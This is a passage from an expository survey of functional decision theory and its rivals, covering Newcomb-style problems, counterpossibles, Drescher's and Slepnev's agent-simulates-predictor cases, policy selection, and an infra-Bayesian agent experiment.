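where "do" means setting a variable and following the arrows forward. For a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, FDT gives

One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

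EDT gives the same figures, but the two theories treat other correlations differently. Suppose termites may have done $1 million of damage to a woman's house. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether they have, and sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either there are no termites and she will pay, or there are termites and she won't. She receives the letter. Under EDT she should pay, because paying would show that there are no termites. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the tickle defence doesn't help, since the letter makes her choice evidence about the termites however well she knows herself.

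Under FDT, she supposes that her decision function has a different output for this letter. A different output would change when she receives the letter, but not whether she has termites. If the chance of termites is 1 percent, a woman who would pay loses $10,990 on average (0.01 × $1,000,000 + 0.99 × $1,000), and a woman who would refuse loses $10,000. So FDT recommends refusing, as does CDT.

### Output, act and disposition

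CDT evaluates a single physical act, while Gauthier and others evaluate one person's disposition. FDT evaluates a function's output for a given input, wherever and whenever anyone computes it.

This matters when the agent had no chance to prepare. If a predictor modelled the woman accurately before she was born, no training could have influenced the forecast, but FDT still recommends one-boxing because the model and the woman compute the same function. It also matters when two people reason identically. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins who get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If one twin trained herself to cooperate, the training would not change the other. Under FDT, she chooses the output of the reasoning they share, so she compares only these two outcomes and cooperates.

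FDT also avoids MacIntosh's difficulty about dropping a disposition once the predictor has made its prediction. An agent who follows FDT sees no gain in switching to two-boxing on Friday night, because the predictor has modelled the procedure that would make the switch. An ordinary person might agree with this and still be tempted into taking both boxes on Saturday.

### An agent who does not know their own function

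FDT appears to be demanding for nonideal agents, since few people could say what function they compute. Yudkowsky and Soares address this in a version of the smoking case. A lesion causes cancer and also makes people like smoking, which is worth $1,000 to those who like it and minus $1 to everyone else. The two groups therefore have different decision functions. A woman has the lesion but can't tell which group she belongs to.

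Under FDT, she evaluates the outputs of the function she is actually using. If her credence in having the lesion is p, she assigns probability p to this function controlling what she does. "Smoke" is then worth $1,000 × p more than "refrain", so she smokes if p is above zero. Like Isaacs and Levinstein's self-confident theories, this calculation uses her actual desires although she doesn't know what they are. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the case is contrived and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

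With the two boxes, a person is more likely to wonder whether the predictor's model really matches the way she decides. *Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* (2026), a forum post, proposes a version of FDT for this situation. The agent starts with the option CDT recommends. She then looks for a correspondence between her own way of deciding and something in the outside world, and weights its benefits by how likely it is to be real. If the predictor is 90 percent accurate when the correspondence holds, and her credence that it holds is c, one-boxing is better when

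c × 0.8 × $1,000,000 > $1,000

or when c is above one in 800. She doesn't have to be able to write down her decision function. She does have to be able to carry out the output she settles on. Parfit's stranded driver can't make himself look trustworthy at will, but the post suggests that he might become willing to pay by concentrating on his gratitude.

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, a blog post based on his referee's report, Schwarz asks why Yudkowsky and Soares assume that the agent is certain she follows FDT. She could instead suppose that she is the kind of agent who one-boxes, which might be true whatever function she uses. This would make the theory easier for people to apply, but would also move it closer to Gauthier's.

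Schwarz thinks the original version has strange consequences. A man is deciding whether to have children, which he is sure would make him miserable, and he suspects that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. Suppose that existing is worth 100 to him, that having children would reduce this by 30, and that his credence about his father is 0.5. If FDT's output were "don't", he would have only an even chance of existing, so that output is worth 50. "Do" is worth 70, so FDT tells him to have children, although he already exists and would be better off without them. A reader of *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* accepts this result, reasoning that agents who win would have children in this case. But the man's choice can no longer affect whether he exists, so it is hard to see why he should make himself miserable for the sake of existing.

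### When two processes compute the same function

William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about which function something computes. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one would not. The two calculators compute different functions if the sign means "negative" there, but the same function if it means "positive". MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't determine which description is correct, so they also don't determine whether a predictor has run the agent's algorithm.

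The pragmatic version of FDT avoids this question. Anyone who relabels the foreign calculator's answers can use it to do sums, whatever its makers meant by the sign. Similarly, an agent needs only a correspondence she can find, test and benefit from, and it can be partial. For example, two negotiators may be alike only in how they respond to a low offer. This seems a good answer for practical purposes, though it makes the recommendation depend on the agent's skill at finding correspondences. Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories who commented on MacAskill's essay, replies instead that anyone who thinks minds are computations already needs facts about which computations are running.

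MacAskill also objects, as Neal did, that most predictors wouldn't model the agent at all. If Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box, a predictor can predict well by asking people where they come from. FDT then seems to recommend two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing never seemed to depend on the predictor's method. Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against such weak methods. He adds that a person's reasoning may still be connected with their compatriots' reasoning, for example if a tenth of Scots grew up with the same fairy tale that affects how they choose.

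Predictors can range from a simple statistical rule to a full simulation, and MacAskill thinks FDT must switch its advice at some arbitrary point in that range. Demski replies that every theory that maximises expected utility has switching points, because a tiny change in the numbers can put a different option ahead. The pragmatic post accepts several switches. It recommends two-boxing when the predictor goes by nationality, and usually when the predictor is a shrewd person relying on gut instinct, but one-boxing when the predictor runs a simulation. The advice about the shrewd person is hard to reconcile with the post's own weighting. If deciding to one-box raised the probability of the million by one percentage point, the expected gain would be $10,000, ten times the $1,000 in the transparent box.

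### Supposing a mathematical falsehood

If an agent's decision function outputs "one-box" for a given input, it is mathematically impossible for it to output anything else for that input. To evaluate two-boxing, an agent using FDT has to work out what would happen if the function had output "two-box", which is like asking what would happen if 6288 and 1048 did not add up to 7336. Philosophers call such suppositions counterpossible.

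Yudkowsky and Soares regard the lack of a good theory of counterpossibles as the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. Their formula takes the graph of dependencies as given, and they don't know how an agent could construct that graph in general. They point out that mathematicians seem to manage this kind of reasoning, for example when they say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, elliptic curves would have different properties.

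Schwarz replies that this kind of reasoning doesn't help FDT. When mathematicians suppose something false, they accept whatever follows from it, and everything follows from a contradiction. If FDT had output "two-box", the opaque box would be empty, but it would also be full and contain a round square. To avoid this, an agent must refuse to draw some of the conclusions that follow from her supposition. She would remain certain of basic arithmetic while supposing something that arithmetic refutes, and her credences would no longer obey the probability calculus. It is also unclear what else she should suppose to be different, such as whether a change in FDT's output for Newcomb's problem would also change its output for the Prisoner's Dilemma.

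Demski answers the point about probability with logical induction, a method from 2016 that assigns sensible credences to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. It works like a market in which traders bet on the statements and gradually correct one another. But Demski admits that so far it has yielded only something like EDT's conditional credences, not the counterfactuals that FDT needs. He thinks this difficulty would be damning if another theory could avoid it, but that none can, because an agent who follows EDT or CDT may also be a computation that can prove what it will do.

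His reply works best for an agent who hasn't finished calculating. Before she knows the output, both options are possible as far as she can tell, so she can form a credence in the forecast supposing she takes each one. Once she knows the output, she knows that one of those suppositions is false, and logical uncertainty no longer helps her.

### Which counterfactual, and act or policy

FDT departs from CDT in two ways that are easy to run together. It uses a different kind of counterfactual, and it selects a policy without taking account of what the agent has observed. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, separate the two by adding a second layer to the causal graph. Each ordinary variable gets a "mechanism" variable that determines how it responds to its causes. The mechanism of a decision is the agent's decision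 rule, and the forecast depends on that rule. The three main theories then calculate

EDT: E(U | act = a, observations)

CDT: E(U | do(act = a), observations)

FDT: E(U | do(rule = r))

where E(U | …) is the expected utility given what follows the bar. FDT also reads "do" in a special way. In an ordinary causal graph, changing a woman's rule changes only her. In a "logical" graph, it changes everything that computes the same rule, including her twin.

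The two distinctions yield six theories. "Updateless" ones choose a rule and ignore observations, and "updateful" ones choose an act in light of them.

| Theory | Newcomb's problem | Both boxes transparent | Prisoner's Dilemma with a twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| CDT | two-box | two-box | defect |
| Updateful FDT | one-box | two-box | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |
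| Updateless CDT | one-box | one-box | defect |
| FDT | one-box | one-box | cooperate |

Only the choice of a policy makes a difference in the transparent-box problem, and only the kind of counterfactual makes a difference in the twin problem. In the original problem, either change is enough to make CDT recommend one-boxing. A causal theorist who assesses rules can therefore recommend one-boxing without counterpossibles, as long as the rule was in place early enough to influence the forecast.

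Applying each theory also requires different information. The information for updateless CDT could come from randomly assigning decision rules to people before the predictor examines them, much as in Greene's second experiment. Updateless EDT requires only observing how people with each rule fare, and MacDermott and his co-authors think it is probably an adequate substitute for FDT. They say nobody yet knows how an agent could find out, even in principle, what it needs to know to apply FDT. Ordinary people can have trouble applying updateless EDT too, since someone who can't identify her own decision rule won't know which statistics apply to her.

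Ignoring observations can pay well. In one version of the transparent problem, the predictor fills the box if it forecasts that the agent would leave the $1,000 on seeing a full box. At 99 percent accuracy, people who would leave it average $990,010, and those who would take both average $11,000. But MacAskill offers a case in which the same kind of policy seems mad. A woman must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box costs $100. The left-hand box is free, but a predictor has put a bomb in it if it forecast that she would go right. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases. She sees the bomb and reads in a note that the predictor expected her to go right. FDT recommends going left, although she will burn to death.

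MacAskill thinks that someone who knows for certain what each option will bring should take the better one. Demski compares the woman to a gambler who made an excellent bet and lost. Someone with the policy of going left saves $100 every time except once in 10²⁴, so the policy is worth having unless she values her life at more than $10²⁶. This argument supports having the policy better than it supports the act of going left. It also ignores that hardly anyone could go left with the bomb in view. If the predictor foresees that, the policy was never available to her, and she should pay the $100.

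### When the agent can compute the forecast

Gary Drescher proposed a case in which more computing power harms an agent, even though it lets the agent find out more. LessWrong's *Agent Simulates Predictor* collects the posts about it.

1. The predictor has too little computing power to simulate the agent. It relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides.
2. The agent has enough power to simulate the predictor, so it works out the forecast before choosing.
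3. Having worked it out, the agent treats the forecast as a known fact that doesn't depend on its choice. Two-boxing then pays $1,000 more, so it takes both boxes.
4. The predictor can follow this reasoning without simulating anything. It forecasts two-boxing and leaves the opaque box empty.

The agent gets $1,000. A weaker agent with the same decision rule couldn't complete step 2, so it would still regard the forecast as depending on the result of its own reasoning. It would one-box and get $1 million, which means the stronger agent ends up with $999,000 less because of its extra computing power.

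An agent who follows CDT loses nothing by computing the forecast, because it would take both boxes anyway. The difficulty affects EDT and any version of FDT that treats the computed forecast as fixed. Neal's participants face a similar problem, since they do better under EDT by refusing to learn which group they belong to. But they only have to avoid being told something, while this agent would have to avoid working out the forecast, which may be harder for people who reason quickly.

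Such a predictor is accurate only because this agent's decision rule always leads it to take both boxes, which is easy to foresee. With a different rule, an agent with far more computing power than the predictor could work out the forecast and do the opposite.

Another objection is that the test is unfair by Greene's standard, because the predictor responds to how the agent thinks and not just to what it does. Whether this objection holds depends on the agent. An agent that works out the forecast, ignores it and takes one box is easy to predict, so it will find the million. But if an agent takes one box only after a calculation too long for the predictor to check, it may find the box empty.

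### Slepnev's model

Vladimir Slepnev turned Drescher's case into a precise model in 2011. In this model, the agent and the predictor both search for mathematical proofs of limited length.

1. The agent examines every proof up to length M, looking for statements of the form "if I do this, I get that much". It then does whatever has the highest proven payoff.
2. The predictor examines every proof up to length N, which is much smaller than M. If it finds a proof of what the agent will do, it fills the box or leaves it empty accordingly. It has an extra axiom, which states that the agent's proof system is consistent.
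3. M is large enough for the agent to trace the predictor's whole search. The agent therefore proves that the opaque box holds some amount X, that one-boxing pays X and that two-boxing pays X + $1,000.
4. The agent would one-box only if it also proved that one-boxing pays more than X + $1,000. It would then have proved two different payoffs for something it actually does, so its proof system would be inconsistent.
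5. The predictor's extra axiom rules this out, so the predictor can prove that the agent will two-box. It leaves the box empty.

The predictor's proof describes the agent's search in general terms instead of going through it step by step, so it can be shorter than N even when M is enormous.

A later variant shows that the result depends on which of the two, the agent or the predictor, can prove that the other's axioms are sound. One uses Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for whole numbers. The other uses the stronger axioms of set theory, which are enough to prove that Peano arithmetic is sound. If the agent searches proofs in arithmetic without limit and the predictor searches short proofs in set theory, the agent two-boxes and gets $1,000, as in Slepnev's model. If they swap proof systems and limits, the agent can prove that it one-boxes if and only if the predictor finds a proof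 that it does. It therefore proves that one-boxing pays $1 million, and takes one box.

The first of these agents has some excuse for two-boxing, because it can't prove that the predictor's axioms are consistent. A person with no reason to trust the predictor's methods might also take both boxes. But the agent doesn't just distrust the predictor; it becomes certain that one-boxing would pay nothing, even though an agent that could be relied on to one-box would have found the million.

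One suggested remedy is to let the agent prove that relying on any proof longer than N leads to only $1,000. It could still look at longer proofs, provided it didn't act on them. Slepnev's agent can't do this, because it always acts on the highest payoff it has proved, however long the proof.

### Choosing a policy first

In *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems*, Abram Demski (2017) proposes that the agent choose a policy before it computes the forecast. The policy determines how the agent will respond to whatever it works out later. At this stage, the agent is uncertain about the forecast but can see that the forecast depends on the policy, so "one-box whatever I find out" looks nearly $1 million better than "two-box whatever I find out". The agent can later simulate the predictor, but it has already decided that the result won't change its choice. This approach applies updatelessness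 to the agent's own calculations instead of its observations.

It is an open question how early an agent should choose its policy. Suppose the agent could compute the forecast in 1,000 steps. If it chooses its policy after 2,000 steps, it already knows the forecast and will two-box. If it chooses after 10 steps, its credences may still be chaotic, and it may not yet understand that the predictor responds to policies. There may be a good time to choose somewhere between 10 and 1,000 steps, but an agent who doesn't know how hard the predictor is to simulate can't be sure of finding it. Demski asks whether there is a principled way to avoid both mistakes. Richard Ngo suggested in a comment that a still earlier stage of reasoning could determine how to use the early one, but the agent would know even less at that stage.

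A complete policy would also be enormous, since it would have to cover everything the agent might later believe. *Predictable Exploration* suggests choosing policies about only a few key beliefs, but says it isn't clear how to select them sensibly. In Newcomb's problem, the belief about the forecast is an obvious candidate. In ordinary life, a person may reach a conclusion before she recognises that she should have decided in advance to disregard it.

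### An infra-Bayesian agent

A computing agent is also limited in the hypotheses it can use about the world. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Vanessa Kosoy explained that an agent has to work with all of its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent. Therefore, none can fully describe a world that contains the agent. Infra-Bayesianism, the theory she helped develop, allows hypotheses that leave some things open. Each hypothesis is a set of possible probability distributions, and the agent evaluates a policy by how well it does under the worst of them. Kosoy said that the approach "basically solves all the paradoxes, like Newcomb's problem".

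Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues built a small software agent of this kind in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). In one of their examples, one slot machine pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and another pays $1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent follows the worst-case rule, so it always plays the second machine, which guarantees an average of at least 40 cents per play.

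For Newcomb's problem, they put $1 in the transparent box and $10 or nothing in the opaque one. The agent chooses a probability p of one-boxing. A predictor of accuracy α reads p and forecasts one-boxing with probability

q = p × (2α − 1) + (1 − α)

so the agent's average reward is 10q + (1 − p). The table gives this reward for the two simplest policies.

| Accuracy (α) | Always one-box | Always two-box |
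|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $5.00 | $6.00 |
| 0.55 | $5.50 | $5.50 |
| 0.9 | $9.00 | $2.00 |
| 1 | $10.00 | $1.00 |

Aryal and colleagues varied the predictor's accuracy from 0.5 to 1 and averaged the results over 1,000 episodes. The agent consistently chose the best policy, two-boxing below an accuracy of 0.55 and one-boxing above it. With these prizes, EDT switches at the same threshold. The method also found the best policies, some of them randomised, in versions of Death in Damascus and a coordination game.

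Aryal and colleagues say that their agent one-boxes for the correct reason, while EDT does so without modelling the causal structure. But they gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and how the forecast depends on its policy, so it had nothing to learn and no uncertainty to which it could apply the worst-case rule. With the same model, an agent that maximised ordinary expected utility over policies would have made the same choices. The experiment therefore supports choosing policies rather than individual acts more than it supports infra-Bayesianism.

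Learning the right policy from experience would be harder. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2021 result by James Bell and others that agents learning the value of each act by trial and error can settle only on ratifiable policies in problems like Newcomb's. Two-boxing is the only ratifiable option there. Kosoy's claim would have better support if an infra-Bayesian agent discovered for itself that the forecast depended on its policy, especially if the predictor were too complex for the agent to model fully.
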